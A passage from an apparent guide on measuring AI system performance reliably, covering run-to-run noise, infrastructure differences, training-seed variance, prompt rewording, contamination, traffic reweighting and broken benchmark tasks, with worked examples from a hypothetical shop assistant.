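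A temperature of zero did not make the coding agents' scores steadier either. The standard deviation rose in four of the six pairings and stayed the same in two. Ten runs are too few to show that the rises were real, since each estimated standard deviation could easily be off by a quarter, but there is no sign of a benefit. DeepSWE-preview's score also fell by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, so a team that used a temperature of zero to get cleaner measurements would have been testing a much weaker agent than the one its users had.

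### How many runs a comparison needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of a score across runs and Δ the gain that a team wants to detect. For 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, each version needs about

n = 2 × ( (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ )²

runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their experiment:

| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
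|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

At the median, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. The smallest numbers in the table are too low for a team starting from scratch, because the formula assumes that σ is known and two runs give a very poor estimate of it. If the team must estimate σ from the same runs, the count of 9 rises to about 10, and counts of one to three rise by a larger percentage.

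These run counts are also for a test of 500 tasks. With 100 similar tasks, σ would be about 3.4 points instead of 1.5, and detecting a 2-point gain would take about 45 runs of each version. Each version would make about 4,500 attempts in total with either 100 or 500 tasks.

These numbers cover only prediction noise on a fixed set of tasks. In the shop's example, where prediction noise accounts for two-thirds of the variance, about two runs of each prompt are enough to detect a 3-point gain on the same 400 requests. Detecting that gain across similar requests in general takes the 485 items calculated earlier, with ten runs of each prompt.

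Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, advise teams to use all the items they have before adding runs. In their example, the budget is 400 attempts and the variance between items is five times the variance between runs of the same item. Running 100 items four times each then gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten items 40 times each.

### Differences between machines

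Rerunning a system reduces noise only if each run is equally likely to come out too high or too low. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, describes a difference in scores that repetition can't average away. Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. It then ran the same Claude model in the same harness on the same tasks, with six different allowances of computing resources.

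The strictest setting gave each task exactly the resources that the test's designers recommended and shut the task down as soon as it exceeded them. The agent scored 6 points higher under the loosest setting, which had no cap, than under the strictest (p < 0.01).

Raising the cap to three times the recommended level cut the share of tasks that failed through infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but any change in the score was within the noise (p = 0.40), because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap altogether cut these errors by only another 1.6 points, yet the score rose by almost 4 points, because the extra memory let the agent solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large collection of Python packages, and under a tight cap they run out of memory before writing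 any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. It gave an agent up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the agent scored 1.54 points higher with the most memory than with the least. If those problems had about as much prediction variance as the median configuration in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point, so chance could explain it. But the scores rose steadily as memory increased, as they would if the effect were real.

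When two versions run on different set-ups, the measured gain has an extra part:

expected measured gain = true gain + (effect of the candidate's set-up − effect of the baseline's set-up)

More runs make the measurement more precise, but they don't shrink a difference caused by the test conditions. Suppose a team tests its baseline under the strictest resource cap in March and its candidate with no cap in April. Even if the change does nothing, a hundred runs of each would give the team a very precise estimate of a 6-point improvement. The p-value would be tiny because the statistical test doesn't account for the difference in caps.

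Anthropic's staff also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though they did not measure the effect. The company recommends using identical hardware and spreading runs over several days. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

A team comparing two versions of its own system can interleave them by running both, in random order, on each item before moving to the next, using the same kind of machine and the same limits. A slow hour or an overloaded database then affects the baseline and the candidate about equally, and most of its effect cancels in the difference between their results. If the shop instead ran its old prompt on a quiet Sunday night and its new one on a busy Monday morning, timeouts in the order database could hide a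 real improvement.

Interleaving runs of the two versions doesn't remove the effect of a resource limit that hurts one version more than the other. A candidate that installs large packages may score below the baseline under a tight memory cap and above it under a loose one. Each result is correct for machines with that cap, so the test's limits need to match the ones users will have.

### Testing a system against itself

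A team can check its whole comparison procedure by comparing a system with itself. The team runs the same prompt twice, labels one set of results "baseline" and the other "candidate", and analyses them as usual. Engineers who run live experiments call this an A/A test. With a significance threshold of 5%, about one A/A test in 20 should give a false alarm. Four or more false alarms in 20 tests would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, and would suggest a fault in the procedure.

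To find differences between set-ups, each labelled copy has to run in the set-up that the real version would use. If candidates always run on newer machines, the copy labelled "candidate" has to run on them too. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a test of this kind, with one system run under six sets of limits.

Comparing a system with itself also shows a team how much its outputs vary when nothing has changed. If two runs of the old prompt disagree on 50 of 400 requests, and the old and new prompts disagree on 56, there is little evidence that the new prompt changed much. Liu and Han's reruns of unchanged harnesses provided this kind of baseline.

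This check can't reveal mistakes in how a team handles data noise. Two copies of a system have the same true pass rate on every item, so no choice of items can favour either copy. Miller warns against counting repeated runs of the same items as independent results, but a team that did so would still get the expected number of false alarms in this check.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

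Variation between attempts also affects users directly. Two measures of this effect are *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k*, the probability that all k succeed.

Suppose an agent makes m attempts at each task and succeeds c times on a particular one. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimates are

pass@k = average over tasks of [ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) ]

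pass^k = average over tasks of [ C(c, k) / C(m, k) ]

For example, ten attempts at a task form 45 pairs. If seven attempts succeeded, both attempts succeeded in 21 pairs and both failed in three. Pass^2, the share of pairs in which both succeeded, is 21/45, or 47%. Pass@2, the share in which at least one succeeded, is 42/45, or 93%. When k is 1, both formulas give the ordinary pass rate.

Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Its rate of success on all five attempts was therefore less than half its average success rate. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures.

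These figures depend on how successes are spread across tasks. With a 34.4% chance of solving each task, DeepSWE-preview would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and fewer than 1% all five times. Its actual results were much less extreme because it nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others.

The right measure depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If a coding agent can run reliable tests and try again, pass@k is relevant, because the user sees only the attempt that worked. The shop's assistant gets one chance with each customer, so pass@1 measures its average service, and pass^5 estimates how often five customers with the same request would all get a correct answer. A change can raise one measure and lower another. Suppose the old prompt always passed the same 70% of requests, and the new one had a 73% chance of passing each request. Pass@1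 would rise by 3 points, but pass^5 would fall from 70% to about 21%.

### Easy questions answered correctly every time

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test based on this kind of consistency. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, 16 correct answers in all (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

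The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Under the stricter rule, they passed 80.5% to 92.4% of families, averaging 85.8%. Models with almost equal single-attempt scores therefore differed by up to 12 points under the stricter rule. Errors in reading images caused about 73% of the wrong answers.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single answers right and passed 92.4% of families. It would have passed only about 70% of families if its errors had been spread evenly over all the questions, but they fell repeatedly on a small number of questions. A developer can investigate failures like these one by one, which is much harder when errors occur at random.

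The test probably makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal. If errors were spread evenly, someone with that accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only about a fifth of the time. A family score below 100% therefore doesn't show that a model is less reliable than a person. The stricter score is also noisy because there are only 136 families. For a model that passes 92.4% of them, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points.

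### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose a different measure of consistency, the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree:

ICC = data variance / (data variance + prediction variance)

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means the system always passes or always fails each item. An ICC of 0 means every item has the same chance of success, so a single result gives no information about which items are hard. Mustahsan and colleagues ran several models 64 times on questions from GAIA, which requires reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. On the 26 hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o with web search was right 6.6% of the time and had an ICC of 0.30. GPT-5 with web search was right 44.2% of the time and had an ICC of 0.63.

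They conclude that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. This rule doesn't work, because the ICC also depends on how much the items differ in difficulty. Their figures imply that GPT-5's results on those GAIA questions varied more from one attempt to the next than GPT-4o's (a prediction variance of about 0.09, compared with about 0.04), even though GPT-5's ICC was twice as high. GPT-4o varied less mainly because it nearly always failed.

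GPT-4o scored 63.5% on FRAMES and GPT-5 scored 77.3%, both with web search, but the ICC fell from 0.74 to 0.50, so the rule would reject the gain for the wrong reason. With 64 attempts at each of 50 questions, prediction noise adds only about half a point to the standard error of either score. The main uncertainty is whether the 50 questions represent the rest, and a higher ICC would not resolve it. The ICC still helps decide whether to add runs or items, but pass^k better shows what users will experience.

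Mustahsan and colleagues also report that the ICC stabilizes after 8 to 16 attempts per question on easier tasks and at least 32 on harder ones. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two attempts to 0.30 with 64. Most of this fall comes from their formula, which estimates the data variance from each question's average score without subtracting the prediction noise that remains in that average. Wang's correction would remove most of the bias, and a team with enough questions could then get a usable estimate from far fewer attempts.

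A language model graded the answers in these experiments, and Mustahsan and colleagues did not check whether it graded consistently. They also counted any attempt that took more than 120 seconds as wrong. Some of the variation they attribute to the agents may therefore have come from the grader or from slow servers.

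## Experiments that repeat training with different seeds

Rerunning a finished model shows how much its score varies, but not how different the model would have been if the team had trained it again. A team that changes the training itself, such as by using new data or a new learning method, has to repeat the training to find out.

### What a training seed fixes

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence of random choices. In pretraining, where a model learns from scratch by predicting text, those choices set the initial weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order of the data. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on example answers, so the seed sets the data order and the starting values of any newly added weights. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of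 attempts that earn rewards more likely. The seed also affects which attempts the model makes and therefore learns from.

*Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 2025 paper, measured two of these sources in small models, training five for each condition. The standard deviation of the final prediction error was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the variances from the two sources added up, the first figure would be about 0.0105. Five models give only rough estimates, but it seems that any small early difference is enough to change the course of training, much as a few tokens did for the coding agents.

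Changing the seed can also leave some sources of randomness fixed. In the software behind *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed changed the initial weights but not the shuffling of the data, so every run used the examples in the same order. The paper therefore describes its standard deviations as lower bounds.

### Why the training run is the unit to repeat

Suppose a team trains R models with one recipe and runs each model K times on the same items. Then

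variance of the recipe's average score = σ_T² / R + σ_P² / (R × K)

where σ_T is the standard deviation of the models' true scores across training runs, and σ_P is the standard deviation of one model's score across repeated test runs. More answers from the same models shrink only the second term. If σ_T is 2 points and σ_P is 1.5, training one model and testing it a hundred times gives a standard error of 2.0 points. Training three models and testing each one once gives 1.4.

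Suppose the shop fine-tunes its own model and wants to know whether adding refund records to the training data helps. It trains three models with the records and three without, then averages each model's score over ten runs on the 400 requests.

| Recipe | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 69% | 72% | 72% | 71% |
| With refund records | 72% | 74% | 76% | 74% |

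The standard deviations across seeds are 1.7 and 2.0 points, so the standard error of the 3-point gain is √((1.7² + 2.0²)/3), or about 1.5. Three models per recipe are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, so the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78, from the t distribution, instead of 1.96. The interval runs from −1.2 to +7.2 points, and the p-value is about 0.12. If the team had treated its 12,000 answers per recipe as independent, the standard error would have been 0.6 points and the gain would have looked certain. If it had trained only one model per recipe, it could have measured a gain as small as 0 or as large as 7 points, depending on the seeds.

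An interval calculated from the spread across seeds accounts for the variation between training runs, but not for the variation from testing on a different set of requests. That second source of variation has to be added separately. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives the same warning about its own intervals.

Giving both recipes the same seed numbers is a much weaker pairing than giving them the same items. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning methods on three shared seeds and found gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. Its paired test gives a 95% interval of 1.64 to 4.65. Ignoring the pairing narrows the interval to about 2.4 to 3.9, because the seed that was best for one method was the worst for the other. Three seeds are too few to tell whether that was a coincidence. The gain is clear from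 either interval, but a team can't count on shared seed numbers to cancel noise.

### Seed variation in pretraining

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in their initial weights. They trained each one on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order and saved 21 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) per run. They tested every checkpoint on 13 benchmarks, calculated the standard deviation of the scores across seeds at each of the 21 points in training, and averaged the results over those points.

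The standard deviation of scores across seeds ranged from 0.2 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 sentence-completion questions, to 2.2 points on COPA, which has 100 questions about cause and effect. It was 1.1 points on the coding test HumanEval, so two models trained the same way except for the seed would differ by 3 points or more on that test about one time in twenty.

These figures are well below the usual confidence intervals for the same benchmarks, which also include data noise. Madaan and colleagues suggest that seed variation is closer to what a team needs when choosing between two training datasets, which is reasonable if the team cares only about those benchmark questions. The figures probably understate the variation in other training runs, because the data order never changed and the models were weak, solving 1.5% of MATH problems and scoring close to chance on MMLU.

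### Seed variation in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning results can vary much more between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. After spending weeks comparing datasets and recipes, they trained one configuration with three seeds. The models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a 1,000-question test, always giving their most probable answer. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from single runs, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

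Two of the three runs nearly agreed and one went wrong, so the standard deviation of 4.4 points describes the results poorly. In the bad run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the grader looked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. A team in this position needs to know how often training fails as well as how good the successful models are, and three runs are too few to show this. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the 95% interval for the standard deviation at 2.3 to 27.7 points. Using 4.4, they calculate that confirming their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe.

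Other properties hardly changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. One difference in accuracy between recipes also persisted. It was 6.9 points, estimated from 15 separately trained models.

The amount of variation between seeds depends on the training recipe, so a team can't assume that it is the same for its baseline and its candidate. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy on a trivia test had a standard deviation of 0.1 points across three seeds of ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.6 points across four seeds of a more elaborate method. The seed can also affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in the most extreme case, five copies of a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. Fine-tuning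 made the models more harmful than the originals whatever the seed.

### Seed variation in reinforcement learning

Estimates of how much results vary between seeds in reinforcement learning differ about tenfold. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models with three seeds per setting and found standard deviations of about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained several smaller models with five seeds and found roughly 1 to 2 points on two maths tests. Verma (2026) reports about 5 points in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few graphics processors.

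The formula given earlier for the number of test runs also works for training runs, with σ as the standard deviation across seeds. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 4 seeds per recipe if σ is 1 point, and 99 if σ is 5 points. Even a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds if σ is 5 points. Verma concludes that most small reported gains from reinforcement learning were measured with too few seeds. That is surely right for teams whose training is as noisy as Verma's. But the gains in *Advantage Collapse* were 5.6 to 9.6 points, and five seeds were more than enough to establish them.

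Some of the measured variation comes from testing rather than training. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical training runs, whose scores varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points on tests of 50 to 127 tasks, and attributes most of this to noise in the tests. A team can separate testing variation from training variation by testing each model several times. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) averages five test runs for each of three trained models, then takes the standard deviation of the three averages. This removes most of the prediction noise without counting the test runs as extra training runs.

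The choice of seed can also change which method scores higher. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared a new method with a standard one on competition maths, using three seeds. On single attempts, the new method scored lower with two seeds (8.3% against 8.4%, and 8.2% against 8.7%) and higher with the one used in the paper's main experiment (8.6% against 7.6%). With 256 attempts per problem, the new method was ahead by 2.3 to 4.4 points on all three seeds. These results support the claim that the new method finds more solutions in many attempts, but not that its first answer is better.

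### Testing reported gains in reasoning

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether published gains would remain when models were evaluated under the same set-up. They ran models released by other groups ten times each on three small maths competitions and three times each on three larger tests. One of the competitions, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than 3 percentage points.

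Many of the models came from applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model already trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Most showed no significant improvement over it. The three Open-RS models, whose creators had reported large gains, scored 28.9% to 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the original. DeepScaleR was the exception. It scored 37.0% and still led the original by 8 points on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning often gave clear gains on models without this earlier reasoning training. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples also often gave clear gains, and raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024.

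Hochlehnert and colleagues used different seeds to retest finished models, not to retrain them, so their results are good evidence about the models people could download but much weaker evidence about the training recipes. They conclude that reliable recipes for reinforcement learning were still lacking. But a disappointing model could have come from a poor recipe or from an unlucky run of a good one, and testing one released model can't show which. A real gain of several points could also fail to reach significance on a test of 30 problems.

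### The signal-to-noise ratio of a benchmark

Because repeating pretraining is expensive, laboratories often compare datasets by training small models on them and assume that the dataset that produces the better small model will also produce the better large model. This works only if the benchmark reliably distinguishes between the small models.

Madaan and colleagues measured reliability by dividing a benchmark's average score by its standard deviation across seeds. MMLU had a ratio of 52 by this measure even though the models were almost guessing, so a high ratio didn't mean that the benchmark could tell good models from bad ones. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, use the spread between different models instead:

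signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoint scores / their average

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. A test of the ratio used models trained on 25 datasets and measured *decision accuracy*, the share of dataset pairs that small models ranked in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did. The ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly.

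Any training run can produce checkpoints, but the variation between them is only a substitute for the variation between seeds, which is what a team wants to know. To test this substitute, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also varied more across initial weights (R² = 0.82) and data orders (R² = 0.86). This justifies using checkpoints to choose a benchmark, but it doesn't mean that the two standard deviations are equal, and Verma warns against putting the checkpoint figure into the formula for the number of seeds. In the Greek models, for example, steady late checkpoints in one of the good runs would not have revealed that another seed could score 8 points lower.

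Averaging both the small and the large models' scores over their last checkpoints raised decision accuracy for the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging only the small models' scores, which is all a team can do before training the large one, raised it to 70.7%. For most individual benchmarks, decision accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

Heineman and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the metric from the number of correct answers to the probability a model gave to the correct answer's text, expressed in *bits per byte*. A small model may fail every hard problem and still give the right solution more probability than a worse model does. Decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average rose from 77.0% to 83.7%, and on the coding test MBPP from 68.3% to 95.3%. Decision accuracy uses the same metric for the small and large models, so the improvement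 shows that rankings by bits per byte carry over to larger models. This is not quite the same as predicting which large model will solve more problems. The metric also needs a known correct text, so it would suit a test of the shop's standard replies better than one of whether the assistant issued the right refund.

### When a team can afford only one training run

Many teams can't repeat their main training run. *Learn from the Gap* (2026), for example, reports single runs because of the cost. Several cheaper methods provide part of the information that repeated runs would.

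Averaging over late checkpoints makes a score depend less on where training happened to stop. It made the difference between Wang's two coding runs much clearer, but it can't show whether two new runs would differ in the same way. The average also describes several versions of the model, so a team that plans to release only the final checkpoint still has to test that checkpoint.

Repeating the experiment at a smaller scale gives an estimate of seed variation and may reveal that a recipe sometimes fails. But the size of the variation can change with the model, as it did between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter coding models, and so can the ranking of recipes. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that some methods that were ahead with little computing power fell behind with more. They fitted a curve to each run's progress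 to estimate the highest pass rate the method could reach. From three runs of their own recipe, they estimated a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for this ceiling, which they then used to judge single runs of other recipes. Calculating part of the model at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, well over the margin of error. A difference of 2 or 3 points would be harder to interpret, especially as other recipes may vary more from run to run.

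A team can also spread its runs over different settings. *Learn from the Gap* justifies its single runs by citing gains across several base methods and kinds of model. If the new recipe does better in all six of six separately trained pairs of models, the p-value is about 0.03, even with one seed each. This is evidence that the recipe tends to help, but it gives little idea of how much it helps in any one setting. The evidence is also unreliable if the team reports only the settings where the recipe worked.

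The remaining option is to claim only that the new model beats the current one, without saying whether the refund records or the seed made the difference. That is enough if the shop has trained one model with refund records and wants to release it. The shop can test the claim with enough requests and repeated answers. The cause becomes important if the shop retrains every month, because next month's model will be trained the same way but with a different seed.

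## Experiments that change the test items, the wording or the grader

A team can find out whether a gain depends on the test by keeping both versions fixed, changing the test's wording, items or grader, and comparing the versions again. Repeated runs and repeated training can't show this because they leave the test unchanged. Published experiments of this kind mostly report how far scores fall, but a team choosing between two versions needs to know whether the gap between them changes. If rewording the test lowers the scores of both of the shop's prompts by 5 points, the new prompt is still 3 points ahead.

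### Rewording and reformatting

Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as its separators, capital letters and spacing, could change accuracy by tens of points. Mizrahi and colleagues (2023) paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and found that the ranking of 20 models depended on the paraphrase. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this early work, also cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

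*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) later traced much of this sensitivity to the grading. The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions. On the science test ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. These scores came from a common automatic method that compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. When a second language model instead compared the written answers with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. For four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

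A well-written grading program can do as well as a model judge. On the MATH benchmark, where the program recognised equivalent forms of an expression, rankings were equally stable under both graders. But better grading didn't remove every effect of wording. People graded the answers that 50 questions per benchmark received under all 12 templates, and 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. These differences mostly cancelled out in the averages.

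In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects from rewording the questions themselves. One language model reworded 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, about 20 times per problem, and another discarded any rewording it classified as changing the answer. Eight open models then answered each wording once, at a temperature of zero. On average, the share of problems that a model solved in at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved in every wording. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K school maths problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

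The 74.7-point gap is weak evidence of how much an average score depends on wording. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of 21 wordings would solve all of them only 34% of the time. The experiment also included no reruns of unchanged wordings for comparison, and just adding white space turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones.

Some rewordings may also have damaged the problems. Breaking a problem into a string of smaller questions did the most harm, making 48.9% of correct answers wrong. The published excerpt of one such rewording contains none of the original measurements, so Phi-4 may have been right to reply that it had too little information. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no person checked the rewordings. They also found that the most harmful rewordings are largely the same across models, which helps comparisons because a rewording that hurts both versions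 of a system equally leaves the gain unchanged.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on reworded versions of three benchmarks. On the knowledge test MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and changing the sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. Some of the synonyms were poor. In the paper's example, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a psychological theory, became "Ladder of necessities".

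The models nevertheless kept almost the same order on MMLU. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.98 when synonyms were swapped in and 0.99 when sentence structure was changed. It was between 0.87 and 0.93 on a reading test and a clinical test. These figures are limited evidence that two similar versions would keep their order, because the models' MMLU scores ranged from 13% to 86% and most pairs were too far apart to swap places.

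The shop could write four rewordings of each request, ranging from a polite paragraph to a misspelled fragment, and check a sample by hand. It would then run both prompts on the original requests and the rewordings, and treat the 2,000 results for each prompt as 400 groups of five. If the gain stays near 3 points in every style, the wording of the test doesn't explain it. If the gain appears only for long, polite messages, the shop needs to know how many customers write that way.

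### Fresh items and memorised items

A reworded test still contains the same underlying problems, so collecting new items by the same method is a stronger check. For the shop, these would be new tickets from the same queue, with rules written in the same way.

The maths competition AIME has new problems every year, so a result from one year can be checked on the next year's problems. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, DeepScaleR's lead of about 8 points on the 2024 problems carried over to the 2025 ones. Other results depend more on the particular items. According to Kostić and colleagues, GSM-Symbolic found that models were especially sensitive to changes in a problem's numbers.

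A score can fall on fresh items because the model had memorised the old ones. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured this effect by creating 2,048 new families of programming tasks and training pairs of models, with each family in the training data of only one model in a pair. Training on a family raised accuracy on it by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the kind of task. The tasks relied on private information that a model couldn't work out for itself, so the effect could be smaller on ordinary tasks, which a model can also solve by reasoning.

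A model that has memorised the test items scores lower on new items written to the same specification. Those new items won't reveal that a test is too narrow, so checking for that requires other kinds of request, on which the score may fall. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which the items are new but their structure is so common in the training data that the model can skip the intended reasoning. New items with the same structure won't reveal this either. The paper recommends choosing alterations before scoring, such as new names, new numbers and irrelevant clauses, and reporting scores with and without them.

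Statistical tests for memorised items are not yet a good substitute for these checks. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found that one method gave false alarms when the suspect items and the comparison items differed in kind, and that another had too little statistical power on sets as small as a benchmark.

Memorisation creates a false gain only if it helps the candidate more than the baseline. This is unlikely when two prompts use the same model, but more likely when the model or its training changes. If the shop trains a new model on refund records that include the tickets behind its test items, the model may remember them. The shop can avoid this by testing on tickets newer than any in the training data. Bean and colleagues point out that even without a leak, methods can become fitted to a popular test because developers keep the techniques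 that do well on it.

### Reweighting to real traffic

A gain on one mix of requests may disappear on another. Suppose 320 of the shop's 400 items are simple requests, such as tracking a parcel, and 80 are disputes over a charge. The 3-point gain could then break down like this:

| Kind of request | Items | Only the new prompt passed | Only the old prompt passed | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
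| Simple | 320 | 28 | 12 | +5 points | 2.0 points |
| Dispute | 80 | 6 | 10 | −5 points | 5.0 points |
| All | 400 | 34 | 22 | +3 points | 1.9 points |

The overall gain is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points. If disputes make up half of the shop's real traffic, the expected gain is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0. In general, if w is a group's share of real traffic,

gain = sum over groups of ( w × group's gain )

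SE = √( sum over groups of ( w² × group's SE² ) )

The team can estimate the shares by sorting a sample of recent tickets. Reweighting raises the standard error from 1.9 to 2.7 points, because 80 items now carry half of the weight. The 400 items become about as informative as 195 items would be without reweighting. If the team knew in advance that disputes were half of its traffic, it could write 200 items of each kind and get a standard error of 2.0 points.

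Reporting each group separately takes many more items. The 95% interval for disputes runs from −14.7 to +4.7 points, so the new prompt may not do worse on them. Even the 10-point difference between the two groups has a p-value of about 0.06. Detecting a 5-point loss on disputes with 80% power would take about 620 disputes, or 3,100 items in total if disputes stayed at a fifth of the test. The larger test may be worthwhile because, if the loss is real, the shop could use the new prompt for simple requests and keep the old one for disputes.

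Reweighting can't help with kinds of request that the test leaves out. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests gave the model only one attempt at each coding problem. The model's gains were on longer and more complex tasks, and Qodo saw them only after building a new test.

### Broken tasks

Even an automated grader can be wrong. In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks in which coding agents change real software projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

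An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the total) as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. Neither count includes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter didn't flag.

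In some tasks, correct solutions failed because the tests required one particular implementation, or enforced requirements that the instructions left out or contradicted. In other tasks, the tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named inadequate checking as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The best models had scored 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score came from broken ones.

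Broken tasks that both versions always fail make a gain look smaller. If 30% of tasks are broken in this way, a 3-point gain on the sound tasks becomes 2.1 points overall, and detecting it takes about 43% more tasks. Faults that favour one version are worse. Anthropic describes tasks from METR that told agents to reach a certain score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

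Correcting faults in a test's tasks or grading can change a score a lot. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Because the expected answer was 96.124991…, one grader had marked 96.12 as wrong. After Anthropic fixed the grading and task faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. The harness change may explain part of the rise.

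### Answers that agents looked up

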